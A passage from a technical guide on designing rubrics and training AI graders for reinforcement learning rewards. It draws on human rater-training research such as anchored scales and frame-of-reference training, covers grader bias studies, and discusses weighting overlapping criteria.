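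Their software puts the criterion before the response, so calls for different criteria could share little text beyond the instructions. Putting the user's prompt and the response first and the criterion last would let the calls share more. This changes the grader's input, so a developer would need to check that the verdicts stay the same.

Joint calls also lose more verdicts when they fail. DeepSeek's five failed joint calls lost 24 verdicts, while its nine failed separate calls lost nine. In training, the software has to grade the affected response again or drop it, because counting missing verdicts as "no" would penalise the response for a network error.

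A developer can also train a grader to give the same verdicts when it scores several criteria together as when it scores each one alone. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* trained the model to match, for each part of a joint answer, the predictions of a slowly updated copy that was given only one criterion. The share of Qwen3-32B's joint verdicts that matched its isolated ones rose from 72% to 88% on ResearchQA and stayed at about 88% on HealthBench.

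Ordinary fine-tuning on the isolated answers did about as well on this measure for Qwen3-14B, at 90.9% against 90.0%. Both methods copy any errors in the isolated verdicts.

### Scales, anchors and checklists

A bare scale from 1 to 5 leaves each rater to decide what a 3 means. In 1963 Patricia Smith and Lorne Kendall proposed a remedy, now called a behaviourally anchored rating scale, which they developed with nurses. It attaches an example of behaviour to points on the scale. The method has four steps:

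1. People who know the job list its important qualities and write examples of good, average and poor behaviour for each.
2. A second group receives the examples in mixed order and assigns each to a quality.
3. The designers drop examples that the second group did not assign to the intended quality.
4. Other raters place each remaining example on the scale, and the designers keep those on which the raters agree.

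A teamwork scale might have "offers to help before anyone asks" near the top and "leaves shared tasks to others" near the bottom. Although the procedure is thorough, a 1975 review by Donald Schwab, Herbert Heneman and Thomas DeCotiis found little evidence that such scales reduced halo or leniency more than simpler forms. Landy and Farr were so unimpressed by decades of work on rating formats that they called for a moratorium on it.

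The mixed-standard scale, which Friedrich Blanz and Edwin Ghiselli published in 1972, hides the scale from the rater by shuffling the statements for all the qualities together. Each quality has three statements, describing good, average and poor performance. The rater marks whether each employee is better than, equal to or worse than each statement. Marking someone as better than the good statement but worse than the average one is contradictory, so these answers help identify careless ratings and bad statements. Early tests gave mixed results on halo, and agreement between raters was often low.

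In the forced-choice forms that the US Army developed in the 1940s, the rater chooses among statements that sound equally favourable, but only some of them distinguish strong officers from weak ones. A hidden key determines the score, so a lenient rater cannot easily raise it. The forms reduced inflated ratings, but raters disliked them, and the hidden key made the results hard to use as feedback.

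A newer version of forced choice looks more promising. Anna Brown, Ilke Inceoglu and Yin Lin (2017) compared it with ordinary scales in ratings of 922 managers on 16 competencies. On the ordinary scales, even unrelated competencies correlated highly. The forced-choice scores were as valid as ordinary scores statistically corrected for this bias, and raters agreed slightly more.

Forced choice is awkward as a reward, however, because clarity can be the strongest quality of a bad response. A developer would need a hidden key or a statistical model to turn such choices into scores that can be compared across a prompt group. The consistency check from mixed-standard scales is easier to adopt. A developer can replace a scale with three yes-or-no statements of increasing difficulty and grade each in its own call. A response that satisfies one statement should also satisfy any easier one. Only four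 of the eight possible answer patterns are consistent, so the check would catch half of random patterns.

AI graders have trouble with vague scales. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) collected ten overall ratings per response from each of 12 graders, on scales of 1 to 5 and 1 to 10. One rating in five, and often more, differed from the grader's most frequent rating of the same response. The ratings also clustered near the top of the scale.

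Yes-or-no criteria produce more exact agreement. In Rao and Callison-Burch's test on 100 chatbot conversations, Gemini 3 Flash matched the reference label on 87% of verdicts for factual accuracy, the only yes-or-no criterion. On the four criteria with ordered levels, it matched 38% to 58% of the time, although 85% to 93% of its scores were within one level of the reference. The comparison favours the yes-or-no format because a guess between two options is right more often, and the criteria also measured different things. A yes-or-no verdict also discards differences in degree, which may be needed to give the responses in a group different rewards.

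Anchored scales can work well with AI graders. In *A Multi-Instance LLM Framework for Rating the Quality of Surgical Feedback* (Kocielnik, Knudsen and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o scored 4,210 remarks by surgeons to trainees on six criteria, using a five-point scale with descriptions for 1, 3 and 5. On a sample of 30 remarks, its agreement with two human raters was 0.54 to 0.79 (weighted kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The average absolute correlation between criteria was only 0.26.

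The study did not compare these anchored scales with unanchored ones, so the anchors may not explain the result. Even with the same anchored scales, two open models agreed only moderately with GPT-4o, at 0.53 and 0.60.

More detailed instructions may improve a grader's consistency more than its ability to tell responses apart. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) found that detailed instructions made scores steadier when the prompt changed, but only marginally improved how reliably the scores separated responses.

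For questions with a known answer, the reference answer may matter far more than the scale. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* removed parts of the rubrics for 12 exam questions and had the same six graders score the same answers again:

| What the graders received | Share of variance due to the answers |
|---|---|
| Official answer, criteria and levels | 0.880 |
| Official answer only | 0.888 |
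| Neither | 0.628 |

Without the official answer, scores also rose by 7.4% of full marks. The experiment measured consistency between graders, not agreement with human markers, but it still suggests that a developer who has a reference answer should include it before spending time on elaborate level descriptions. A cover letter or a piece of fiction may have no such answer, so the grader has to rely more on the descriptions.

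The top level needs especially careful wording. On the learner essays in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, 36.3% of the human raters' scores were 4 or 5, compared with no more than 4.2% for any of the three language models. The top grammar level described the writing as native-like, and a grader that reads this literally may almost never award it. Rao and Callison-Burch propose testing a version that describes observable features instead.

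### Wording the criteria

*GIM* (2026), a benchmark for tasks that combine several kinds of knowledge, gives four rules for criteria. Each should be clear, test exactly one thing, be something a grader can assess from the response, and not depend on the other criteria. Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, list nine ways in which rubrics break such rules:

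- A criterion uses subjective language.
- It gives the grader nothing to check against.
- It contains several requirements.
- It measures something other than what the task asks for.
- It is too rigid to accept other good answers.
- It is easy to satisfy without doing the task well.
- It duplicates another criterion.
- The rubric omits an important requirement.
- The weights do not match the criteria's importance.

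The problem with weights is easy to overlook because each criterion may look sensible by itself. Aich and colleagues had five expert personas, generated by a language model, vote on whether each criterion was essential. In 10 of 48 rubrics written by human experts, the criteria that fewer personas considered essential tended to carry more points. Because the panel was simulated, these rubrics need human review before anyone concludes that the human experts were wrong.

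Asking a model to find the fault in a rubric is unreliable. Aich and colleagues deliberately damaged 60 good rubrics in eight ways and showed Claude Opus 4.8 the damaged and original versions. It named the correct fault, or correctly found none, in 56.7% of cases. It recognised only 18% of the undamaged rubrics as sound and missed all 60 cases in which the criteria gave the grader nothing to check against.

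Overlap between criteria is harmful because one quality earns points twice, which changes its effective weight. The overlap can also be detected in the verdicts. Yazdani and colleagues examined the most similarly worded pairs of criteria, controlling for the overall quality of each response, and found that the share of pairs whose verdicts still overlapped was 3.4 to 11.9 percentage points higher than expected by chance.

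A developer can use Smith and Kendall's second step to test whether criteria overlap. The developer writes a short example of success or failure for each criterion, shuffles the examples and asks someone else to match them to the criteria. If that person keeps matching examples of "professional" to "polite", the two descriptions need merging or rewriting. The test takes a few minutes per rubric and requires no extra grader calls during training.

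Automatic repair can also be done just once per rubric. *RubricCraft* (2026) builds and repairs rubrics for spreadsheet tasks, using an average of 13.9 model requests per task, then freezes the rubric and grades each later response in a single pass. For a prompt that returns many times during training, building a better rubric may take less compute than making several extra calls for every response.

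### What to hide and what to show

Human markers can't easily ignore what they know about a student. In a 2013 experiment by John Malouff and colleagues, university markers watched a student give a good or a poor oral presentation, then graded unrelated written work by the same student. They gave the written work higher marks after the good presentation. Hiding the student's name is an easy way to prevent this.

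A developer can remove from the AI grader's prompt the name of the model that wrote the response, other graders' opinions, and the attempt numbers and earlier scores that Kapetanovic and colleagues tested. The developer can also leave out the weights, because code applies them later and a heavily weighted criterion might otherwise influence the other scores.

Removing names does not hide a response's style. Mikhailov and colleagues paired graders with response models from the same family, and in nine of 12 pairings the grader favored its own family's responses, particularly on naturalness and overall quality. This bias may do less harm in GRPO than in a comparison of different models, because one policy writes all the responses in a prompt group. But a grader that favored the responses most typical of its family would still distort the reward.

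A preference for longer responses also distorts the reward, and length can't be hidden from a grader that has to read the response. Ten of the 12 graders in the same study favoured longer responses more often than people did. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* found no such preference when graders had official answers and marking rules. Specific criteria may reduce the effect of length, but the two studies also used very different tasks.

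Another option is to show the grader only the part of the response that a criterion concerns. For a criterion about a drug dose, a first call could copy out every sentence that mentions a dose, and a second could judge those sentences. The response's tone and length would then be less likely to influence the score. But the extra call costs money, and it may leave out a warning elsewhere in the response that changes how the dose should be judged.

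Blinding should not remove evidence that the grader needs. When *RubricCraft* recalculated each spreadsheet before grading, so that the grader saw current values, verdict flips fell by about half and false passes fell by a third. A better rubric could not have fixed these problems, because the grader had been judging incomplete evidence.

### Choosing an order

For joint grading, a fixed order is the simplest choice and needs no extra calls, but it can give the first criteria too much weight.

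Shuffling the order reduced halo slightly in Kim's study. For a reward, the developer should shuffle only between prompt groups, not within them.

Averaging over several orders costs more but can correct the weights within a group. Take the earlier example in which half of each score leaks into the next and four criteria should count equally. The table shows each criterion's effective weight:

| Order of the criteria | First criterion | Second | Third | Fourth |
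|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original order | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.38 | 0.25 |
| Reversed order | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.47 |
| Average of the two | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.36 |

Averaging scores from two orders takes one extra call per response and reduces the largest weight from almost twice the smallest to 1.13 times the smallest. Real position effects are less regular, and averaging helped in only half of Xu and colleagues' tests, so a developer should try two orders on an anchor set before paying for more.

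### Rewriting a poor rubric

Suppose a tenant asks for an email to a landlord of at most 120 words. The boiler stopped working on Monday, and the tenant wants a repair by Friday. An invented first attempt at a rubric asks for a score from 1 to 10 on each of three criteria:

- The email is complete, clear and professional (5 points).
- It is well written and polite (3 points).
- It would persuade the landlord (2 points).

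A developer can improve it in six steps:

1. **Separate the requirements.** The three lines contain six requirements. A complete but muddled email has no obvious score on the first line.
2. **Ask for evidence.** "Complete" becomes three facts that the email should contain. "Persuade" has to go, because the email does not contain the landlord's reaction.
3. **Remove overlap.** "Professional" and "polite" both reward tone, so one criterion about insults, threats and accusations replaces them. "Clear" and "well written" become one criterion about how easily the landlord can find the request.
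4. **Describe the levels.** The criterion about the request gets three levels, each of which a grader can recognise in the text.
5. **Add what is missing.** The first draft ignores the word limit, and it would allow the email to invent earlier complaints.
6. **Set the weights.** The fault and the deadline matter more than the day on which the boiler stopped.

| Criterion | Possible values | Weight | Checked by |
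|---|---|---|---|
| States that the boiler is not working | yes or no | +4 | grader |
| Gives Friday as the deadline for the repair | yes or no | +3 | grader |
| States that the boiler stopped on Monday | yes or no | +1 | grader |
| Makes the request easy to find | 0: the landlord has to infer it; 0.5: it appears after the second sentence; 1: it appears in the first two sentences | +2 | grader |
| Has no more than 120 words | yes or no | +2 | code |
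| Contains an insult, threat or accusation | yes or no | −4 | grader |
| States a fact that the tenant did not provide | yes or no | −3 | grader |

An email can meet every positive criterion in the new rubric and still read like a list of facts. If that matters, the developer could add a separate criterion for style, with examples of stiff and natural wording.

Code counts the words, which leaves six criteria for the grader. For a prompt group of eight responses, the main designs need these numbers of calls:

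| Design | Calls | What can still distort the scores |
|---|---|---|
| All eight responses and all six criteria together | 1 | Other responses, other criteria and order |
| One criterion per call, with all eight responses together | 6 | Other responses and their order |
| One response per call, with all six criteria | 8 | Other criteria and their order |
| One response and three criteria per call | 16 | The other two criteria and their order |
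| One response and all six criteria, in original and reversed order | 16 | Other criteria and irregular position effects |
| One response and all six criteria, in six balanced orders | 48 | Other criteria |
| One response and one criterion per call | 48 | The impression the response itself makes |
| The same, with three yes-or-no statements replacing the scale | 64 | The impression the response itself makes |

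The impression a response makes can affect the scores in every row. The second design is the closest to the old advice to rate everyone on one trait at a time, and it takes little compute. But a manager following that advice fills in one form after another, whereas this design shows the grader every response at once. A response's score can therefore shift away from the others (contrast) or toward them (assimilation).

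A developer can compare the designs on a few dozen prompt groups that have trusted scores. The most useful measure is how often each design gives the higher reward to the better of two responses in the same group, because GRPO learns from differences within a group. If eight joint calls rank responses as well as 48 separate ones, the money saved may be better spent on more responses or more trusted scores.

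## Training the grader to a shared standard

Changing the rating form helped less than psychologists had hoped, so many of them tried training the raters. The results depended heavily on what the training taught. Raters taught to avoid halo and leniency produced scores that looked better but could be less accurate, while those who practised on scored examples tended to become more accurate.

A developer faces a similar choice between adding a warning to a grader's prompt, which takes a minute, and collecting good scored examples, which requires experts and more time.

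### Four kinds of rater training

Woehr and Huffcutt (1994), in *Rater training for performance appraisal*, divided rater training into four kinds and combined the results of 29 studies. The table shows the closest counterpart of each kind for an AI grader and what each kind improved, as Vergis, Leung and Roberston (2020) summarise it in *Rater Training in Medical Education*.

| Training | What raters learn | What improved | Counterpart for an AI grader |
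|---|---|---|---|
| Rater error training | To recognise and avoid halo, leniency and similar errors | Less halo and leniency | A warning in the prompt |
| Performance dimension training | What each criterion means, before they see any work | Less halo | A definition of each criterion |
| Behavioural observation training | To record specific behaviour before judging it | More accurate observation | An instruction to look for evidence first |
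| Frame-of-reference training | A shared standard for each score, through practice on scored examples with feedback | More accurate ratings | Scored examples in the prompt, or further training |

The best-known evidence against error training is a 1980 experiment by Bernardin and Pence, which Raczynski (2014) reviews in a dissertation on training essay raters. In the experiment, 72 students were randomly assigned to three groups before rating two instructors on 13 qualities. One group learnt about halo and leniency. Another learnt what each quality meant and saw examples of low, middling and high performance. The third had no training.

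The students with error training showed less halo and leniency, but their ratings were significantly less accurate than those of both other groups, including the one with no training. This experiment alone would be weak evidence, because the reference scores came from a separate group of raters whose qualifications are unclear. But Elaine Pulakos found the same pattern in 1984 with 108 students and reference scores from experts. In her study, the group that had only error training gave scores that varied the most across qualities but were the least accurate.

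A likely reason is that raters who learn to see similar scores as a mistake can make their scores differ without making them more accurate. Suppose an instructor deserves 5 out of 7 for both preparation and clarity. A rater who gives a 6 and a 4 avoids the appearance of halo, but both scores are off by one point.

More practical error training did not clearly help either. Borman (1979), in *Format and Training Effects on Rating Accuracy and Rater Errors*, tested a programme in which raters scored videotaped interviews and discussed how each one might mislead them. The programme did not significantly improve accuracy among 123 raters. Raczynski questions this result because the experts who supplied the reference scores used a different scale from the raters.

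Frame-of-reference training spends its time on the standard instead of the errors. Gorman, Jackson and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond rating accuracy*, describe a typical session of about 45 minutes:

1. The trainer reads out the definition of each quality and the descriptions on its scale.
2. The trainer describes behaviour that would earn different scores.
3. The raters watch a practice video and score it. The person in the video does well on some qualities and badly on others.
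4. The group compares and discusses the scores.
5. The trainer explains which score the person should have received on each quality, and why.

The mixed performance in the practice video is useful because a rater who relies on one general impression will get some scores wrong.

Raczynski reports that Woehr and Huffcutt found this training had a large positive effect on accuracy. *Rater training revisited* (Roch, Woehr and colleagues, 2012) repeated their analysis with more than four times as many studies and confirmed that the training works, though it does not improve every kind of accuracy equally. One of the two measures that improved most, Borman's differential accuracy, is close to what GRPO needs from a grader. For each criterion, it correlates a rater's scores for different people with the trusted scores.

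Several findings suggest caution about rater training. Gorman and colleagues combined data on 471 students and found that training helped most with recognising poor performance, but the students had rated only one weak and one strong candidate. In medical education, Vergis and colleagues found 14 studies of rater training, and only four showed a benefit. Most of the 14 were small or poorly reported. The only high-quality study tested a four-day workshop, which improved agreement between raters for at least eight months.

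In a 1998 study by Sara Weigle, 16 essay raters became more consistent after frame-of-reference training but still differed in severity. A trained grader may therefore still need corrections based on an anchor set.

Practice and feedback seem to improve raters' accuracy more than instruction does. *Rater training* separated the parts of a frame-of-reference course and compared them with a demanding control condition. Repeated practice made ratings more accurate, and feedback strengthened this effect. The instructional content improved agreement between raters but did not make them more accurate than the control group.

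### Warnings

An instruction such as "do not let the order of the options influence you" is the closest thing to error training in a prompt. Xu and colleagues tested it along with four other changes, using the bias described earlier, in which a grader prefers a score because of its place in the list of score descriptions. The table shows how much of the bias remained, averaged over 12 combinations of grader and dataset:

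| Change to the prompt | Bias relative to the original prompt |
|---|---|
| Give the score descriptions as prose instead of a list | 1.21 |
| Tell the grader to ignore the order | 0.99 |
| Show the grader its own earlier score and ask it to score again | 0.94 |
| Ask for a step-by-step check | 0.92 |
| Add two worked reference points, one at each end of the scale | 0.66 |

The warning had almost no effect on the bias, while the reference points removed about a third of it. Bias here means the spread of the grader's preferences for different positions, on a logarithmic scale. A position one standard deviation more popular than average multiplied the odds of choosing the score there by about 1.46 with the original prompt and 1.28 with the reference points. The bias was still statistically significant in 11 of the 12 combinations.

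This fits the evidence from humans that examples work better than warnings, but it tests only the order of score descriptions, not halo or the order of criteria. Xu and colleagues also did not report whether these prompts brought the scores closer to human scores.

The other warnings described earlier had mixed results. One helped GPT-4.1 ignore an earlier record in only one of two tests by Kapetanovic and colleagues. Xiong and colleagues told graders to judge a single criterion, but the graders still tended to favour the same response on every criterion.

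A warning against halo carries an extra risk. A grader told to "avoid giving similar scores on different criteria" might spread its scores without good reason, as Bernardin and Pence's students did. The correlations between criteria would then fall even though the scores had become less accurate.

### Definitions and evidence

Performance dimension training teaches raters what to look for, and a single sentence can do the same for an AI grader. In *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, Lail and Markham (2026) used 1,753 questions from RewardBench 2, a newer version of the benchmark for reward models. The grader rates four responses to each question from 1 to 10 and passes only if the one correct response gets the highest rating, with no ties.

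The standard prompt lists general qualities such as helpfulness and depth. Lail and Markham added one sentence to it for each type of question. For mathematics, they told the grader to focus on valid reasoning and an accurate final answer. The added sentences raised GPT-5.4's accuracy from 71.7% to 74.7% at almost no extra cost. When the grader's score for each response was the average of eight ratings, they raised accuracy from 81.5% to 83.6%.

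With single ratings, most of the gain came from mathematics, where accuracy rose by 12 percentage points. Accuracy on questions with strict formatting requirements fell slightly, by no more than chance could explain. The experiment used one overall rating per response, so it does not show whether definitions also reduce halo, as they seem to in people.

Observation training has a weaker counterpart for AI graders. People often watch an employee for weeks and fill in the form from memory, so notes can preserve details they would otherwise forget. An AI grader has the whole response in its prompt, though it can still overlook something. Asking it to find evidence first may help, but in the table above the step-by-step check removed only 8% of the order bias.

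Other evidence on reasoning before scoring is mixed. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues, 2026) reports a pilot in which telling DeepSeek-V3.2 to reason step by step reduced its marking errors on physics questions. A version of the model that always reasons before it answers did not improve in the same way.

Observation training does not always help people either. Robert Heneman compared it with error training and a control condition in an experiment, and the results did not support the hypotheses. The raters were more accurate about general traits than about specific behaviour.

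### Scored examples

Scored examples are the easiest part of frame-of-reference training to copy into a prompt. They can make a grader's scores look much better without improving its judgement, as the physics essays in Yeadon and colleagues' study show.

Each of the 55 scripts contained five short essays on topics such as interpretations of quantum mechanics. Five human markers gave marks out of 100 in steps of 5. Five AI graders, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, marked the same work with no guidance, with the official marking guidance, and with the guidance plus five marked scripts. These examples ranged from the 5th to the 95th percentile of the human marks. The table gives results for the average of the five AI graders, except for the spread, which pools their individual marks:

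| What the graders received | Average error | Standard deviation of marks | Rank correlation with human average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 13.4 | 11.0 | 0.09 |
| Marking guidance | 12.9 | 9.8 | −0.04 |
| Guidance and five marked scripts | 3.2 | 4.3 | 0.03 |

With examples, the graders' error fell to less than half of 6.8 marks, the typical difference between two human markers. But the graders were no better at telling strong scripts from weak ones. They had learnt roughly where marks usually fall and bunched their own marks there.

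By a rough calculation, giving every script the overall average without reading any of them would have produced an error of only about 2.3 marks, compared with the error of 3.2 marks. The human marks had a standard deviation of 6.1, but the markers barely agreed with one another, so their averages for different scripts must have been close together.

The weak agreement between human markers also limits what the study can show about ranking. The rank correlation between two markers averaged just 0.05. Yeadon and colleagues report a reliability of 0.035 for a single marker, so even a perfect judge of quality could expect a correlation of only about 0.39 with the average of all five markers. The results therefore do not prove that examples never improve ranking, or that the AI graders judged the essays worse than people did.

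Most of the visible improvement would not help GRPO, because shifting or compressing all the marks in a group leaves the advantages unchanged. Bunching the marks together may even do harm if the grader can use only a few fixed values, because more responses to the same prompt will tie.

Wrong reference material can also mislead a grader. Yeadon and colleagues had the same models mark answers to 1,151 school and textbook questions. Giving the models the correct solution cut their average error from 12.7% of the available marks to 8.3%, but giving them a deliberately false one raised it to 31.6%. Sometimes all five graders gave zero marks to an answer that people had marked as fully correct. The experiment used solutions instead of scored examples, but it is a good reason to have a second expert check the score of every example in a prompt.

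Lail and Markham tested a kind of example that takes less work to produce. Before GPT-5.4 rated a response, they showed it one response to a different question, with a score that GPT-5.4 had given earlier. This raised accuracy by one to two percentage points when the grader rated each response once. An example from a different type of question worked about as well as one from the same type, which suggests that the examples made the grader use the scale more consistently but taught it little about quality. Averaging eight ratings also made the scores more consistent, and adding an example then raised accuracy only from 81.5% to 81.7%.

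Since the scores in those examples came from the grader itself, they could not have taught it anyone else's standard. Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, used examples that people had scored. Their graders rated 405 answers to health questions in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam for clarity, helpfulness, accuracy and completeness. The table shows how well the scores correlated with human ones across all four criteria:

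| Grader | Correlation with human scores |
|---|---|
| Three open models without extra training | 0.08 |
| The same three after training on human scores and preferences | 0.13 |
| One of them, Sarvam-M, after training and with human-scored examples in the prompt | 0.18 |

Human-scored examples in the prompt seem to have done more for the grader studied by Mukherjee and colleagues than correct its severity and spread. To test whether rescaling alone could explain the gain, they fitted a linear correction to the trained grader's scores, using answers that people had scored. The correction never matched the gain from putting examples in the prompt, however many of these answers they used.

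The gain is still small. A correlation of 0.18 accounts for only about 3% of the variance in the human scores. The result also comes from a single model, and the researchers used the same correlation to choose the best grader at each stage, which may inflate the results for later stages.

Training mainly spread the scores out. The standard deviation of the three models' scores rose from 0.32 to 1.08 times that of the human scores. Mukherjee and colleagues split the change in the scores into parts and found that no more than 3.5% of it was a move towards the human scores at any stage, with or without examples.

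These studies did not choose their examples to reduce halo. A developer who wants to do that can borrow the mixed performances from frame-of-reference training. The invented set below teaches a grader to score clarity in answers about medicines:

| Example answer | Accurate | Clarity score out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the right dose in short, plain sentences | yes | 5 |
| Buries the right dose in a long, muddled paragraph | yes | 2 |
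| Gives the wrong dose in short, plain sentences | no | 5 |

The third example contradicts the assumption that accurate answers are clear. Without it, a grader could score the set fairly well by relying on that assumption. Each example should also include a sentence explaining its score, just as the trainer explains scores in the last step of a session.

The examples should use the same scale and format as the real task. In *The Development of Training Programs to Increase Accuracy with Different Rating Formats*, raters agreed more when their training matched the form they later used. The examples' scores should cover the whole scale, because a grader that sees only 3s and 4s may rarely give anything else. The grader should be given the same examples in the same order for every response in a prompt group, so that the examples do not favour some responses over others.

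### Practice with feedback

A prompt can show a grader examples, but the grader does not get to practise on them and learn from its mistakes. Further training can provide this. The training method from *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation*, mentioned earlier, is called Self-Anchored Rubric Alignment (SARA). Its feedback comes from the grader's own isolated judgements. Each training step works as follows:

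1. The grader judges a response on a whole rubric in one call, writing a short analysis and a verdict for each criterion.
2. Software separates the analyses from the verdicts and formatting.
3. A slowly updated copy of the grader reads each analysis with only the matching criterion in its prompt. At every token, it gives its own probabilities for what should come next.
4. Training moves the grader's probabilities towards those of the copy.

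The copy keeps 99.9% of its old parameters at each step and takes the rest from the grader, so that it stays a stable reference. The quantity that training minimises is

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_i \sum_{t \in A_i} D\!\left(p_t,\; q_t^{(i)}\right) + 0.4\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{preserve}}$$

Here $A_i$ is the set of tokens in the analysis for criterion $i$, and $|A|$ is the total number of analysis tokens. The grader has the whole rubric in its prompt and gives the probabilities $p_t$. The copy has only criterion $i$ and gives $q_t^{(i)}$. $D$ measures how far apart $p_t$ and $q_t^{(i)}$ are, and is zero if they are identical.

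The last term covers the verdicts and formatting. For these, the copy also gets the whole rubric, so the method changes a joint verdict by changing the analysis before it, not by directly training the verdict to match the isolated one. Training also shuffles the criteria and sometimes adds irrelevant ones, to expose the grader to the conditions that cause interference.

The table shows how often joint verdicts matched isolated ones before and after training. FLASK is a collection of general instructions with three criteria per response. The last column compares the joint verdicts with those of GPT-4.1.

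| Grader | Match on ResearchQA | Match on FLASK | Match on HealthBench | Agreement with GPT-4.1 on HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 77.4% → 91.4% | 72.0% → 81.0% | 81.9% → 87.4% | 77.3% → 73.1% |
| Qwen3-14B | 76.8% → 90.0% | 72.2% → 80.3% | 87.4% → 90.3% | 79.5% → 80.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 72.0% → 88.0% | 70.1% → 83.6% | 88.7% → 88.1% | 81.5% → 81.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.1% → 85.3% | 60.9% → 72.2% | 73.3% → 83.0% | 72.6% → 75.5% |

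Consistency improved in 11 of the 12 cases, but fell by 0.6 percentage points for Qwen3-32B on HealthBench. The paper attributes this to the grader already being fairly consistent there and to yes-or-no verdicts providing less information for training. However, Qwen3-14B started from almost the same level with the same kind of verdict and did improve. The drop also amounts to at most three verdicts, because the test had only 50 conversations with at most ten criteria each.

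Training on one dataset also helped on another. After training on ResearchQA alone, Qwen3-14B's joint and isolated verdicts matched 82.0% of the time on FLASK, slightly more often than after training on FLASK. Trained graders may need more compute, though. Qwen3-8B's answers on HealthBench grew from an average of 405 tokens to 611 after training, which offsets some of the savings from joint grading.

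Qwen3-8B's results also show that a grader can become more consistent without becoming more accurate. After training, its joint verdicts matched its isolated ones more often, but their agreement with GPT-4.1 fell by about four points. The joint verdicts had agreed with GPT-4.1 more often than the isolated ones before training, so the method was pulling better verdicts towards worse ones. GPT-4.1 is itself only another grader, and the test was small, but one would expect a fall like this when the isolated verdicts used as the target are wrong.

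In frame-of-reference training, experts give raters feedback. SARA is more like asking raters to practise until their scores on a full form match the scores they give one criterion at a time. This can improve accuracy only if scores given separately are more accurate than scores given together.

Expert target scores are also imperfect. Gorman and colleagues point out that experts may disagree and that researchers define "true" scores in different ways. In their studies, three experienced raters scored each video separately and then agreed on a final score. A developer can do the same for training examples and leave out any the experts cannot agree on.

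### What does not carry over, and what a model makes possible

Rater training may work partly by motivating raters. *The Effect of Ability and Motivation on the Accuracy of Performance Evaluation* suggests that short courses probably work this way, because a rater's ability is hard to change. Its experiment, however, found no significant effect of ability or motivation on accuracy, and Heneman concluded that raters are already highly motivated and need more skill. If motivation explains part of the benefit, a developer should not expect that part from training an AI grader.

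Accountability gives managers a reason to check their scores, because they may have to defend them to colleagues. An AI grader has no reputation or job to protect, though telling it that an expert will audit its scores might still change them, as any change in wording might. A developer should test such a sentence like any other change to the prompt.

Leaving out group discussion may not make raters much less accurate. Raczynski randomly assigned 66 essay raters to train either in a group or at their own pace, with the same kind of scored examples. Both groups then scored 50 essays with about equal accuracy.

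Human graders' training wears off, but a developer can include the same examples in a model's prompt on every call. Every copy of the model can also have exactly the same training, whereas trained people still differ in severity. The developer can give each criterion its own examples without anyone having to remember them all.

Training is also easier to test with an AI grader than with human raters. In one study of online and classroom training, 16 raters scored the same 70 essays before and after training, so the comparison relied on the assumption that they would not remember their first scores. A developer can compare several kinds of training on the same responses without that assumption, because a fresh call to an AI grader has no access to earlier scores.

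One useful comparison has four versions of the prompt:

- no examples
- the examples without their scores
- the examples with their correct scores
- the examples with the same scores shuffled among them.

If the correct scores work no better than the shuffled ones, the grader has probably learnt only which scores are common. If the correct scores help the grader choose the better of two responses to the same prompt, it has learnt something about quality that GRPO can use. The test responses must not include any of the examples, so Yeadon and colleagues removed their five marked scripts from the test. A developer should likewise keep an anchor set that never appears in the grader's prompt or training data.

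## Combining criterion scores and several graders

Even a good grader makes some errors in its criterion scores. The formula that turns those scores into a reward can reduce or amplify these errors, and adding more graders helps only if they make different errors.

### When one quality counts twice

A rubric for a medical answer might have three equally weighted criteria, "gives the correct dose", "is well organised" and "is easy to follow". The last two measure nearly the same thing, so clear presentation gets twice as much weight as the correct dose.

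Aich and colleagues suggest a simple test for such overlap, which is to remove one criterion and check whether this changes what the rubric evaluates or only how it distributes the points. If only the distribution changes, the criterion is redundant. A prerequisite for another criterion is not redundant, because it can be met when the other is not. For example, a data file can have a valid format and still lack the required fields.

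However, merging similar criteria can remove useful emphasis. *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026) uses a language model to write criteria from the viewpoints of several roles and removes only exact duplicates. If criteria written independently for several roles require much the same thing, that requirement may be important, and merging them would reduce its influence. A developer who considers it important can still merge the criteria and deliberately give the remaining one more weight.

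Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, filter out overlapping criteria as they build a rubric. A language model writes an initial rubric after reading the prompt and eight sample responses. If more than two samples meet a criterion, the model splits it into narrower ones. Filters then discard any new criterion that largely repeats an existing one, or that ranks a weak model's responses above a strong model's. The process stops after 15 rejections. On one benchmark, it increased the average number of criteria per rubric from 7.4 to about 20.

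The second stage, developed at Meta like the first, adjusts the weights for any correlation that remains:

$$\mathbf{w} \propto \Sigma^{-1/2}\,\mathbf{1}$$

Here $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each criterion's scores vary and how they vary together, and $\mathbf{1}$ is a list of ones. The formula transforms the criterion scores so that they are uncorrelated and have equal variance, then weights the transformed scores equally.

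In the medical rubric, suppose the two presentation criteria have a correlation of $r$, the dose is unrelated to both, and all three scores have a variance of 1. Each presentation criterion then gets a weight of $1/\sqrt{1+r}$ for every 1 that the dose gets. With $r = 0.8$, that is 0.745. The table scales the weights to add up to 1:

| Method | Well organised | Easy to follow | Correct dose | Share of reward variance due to presentation |
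|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 78% |
| Correlation-adjusted weights | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 67% |
| Remove "easy to follow" | 0.50 | – | 0.50 | 50% |

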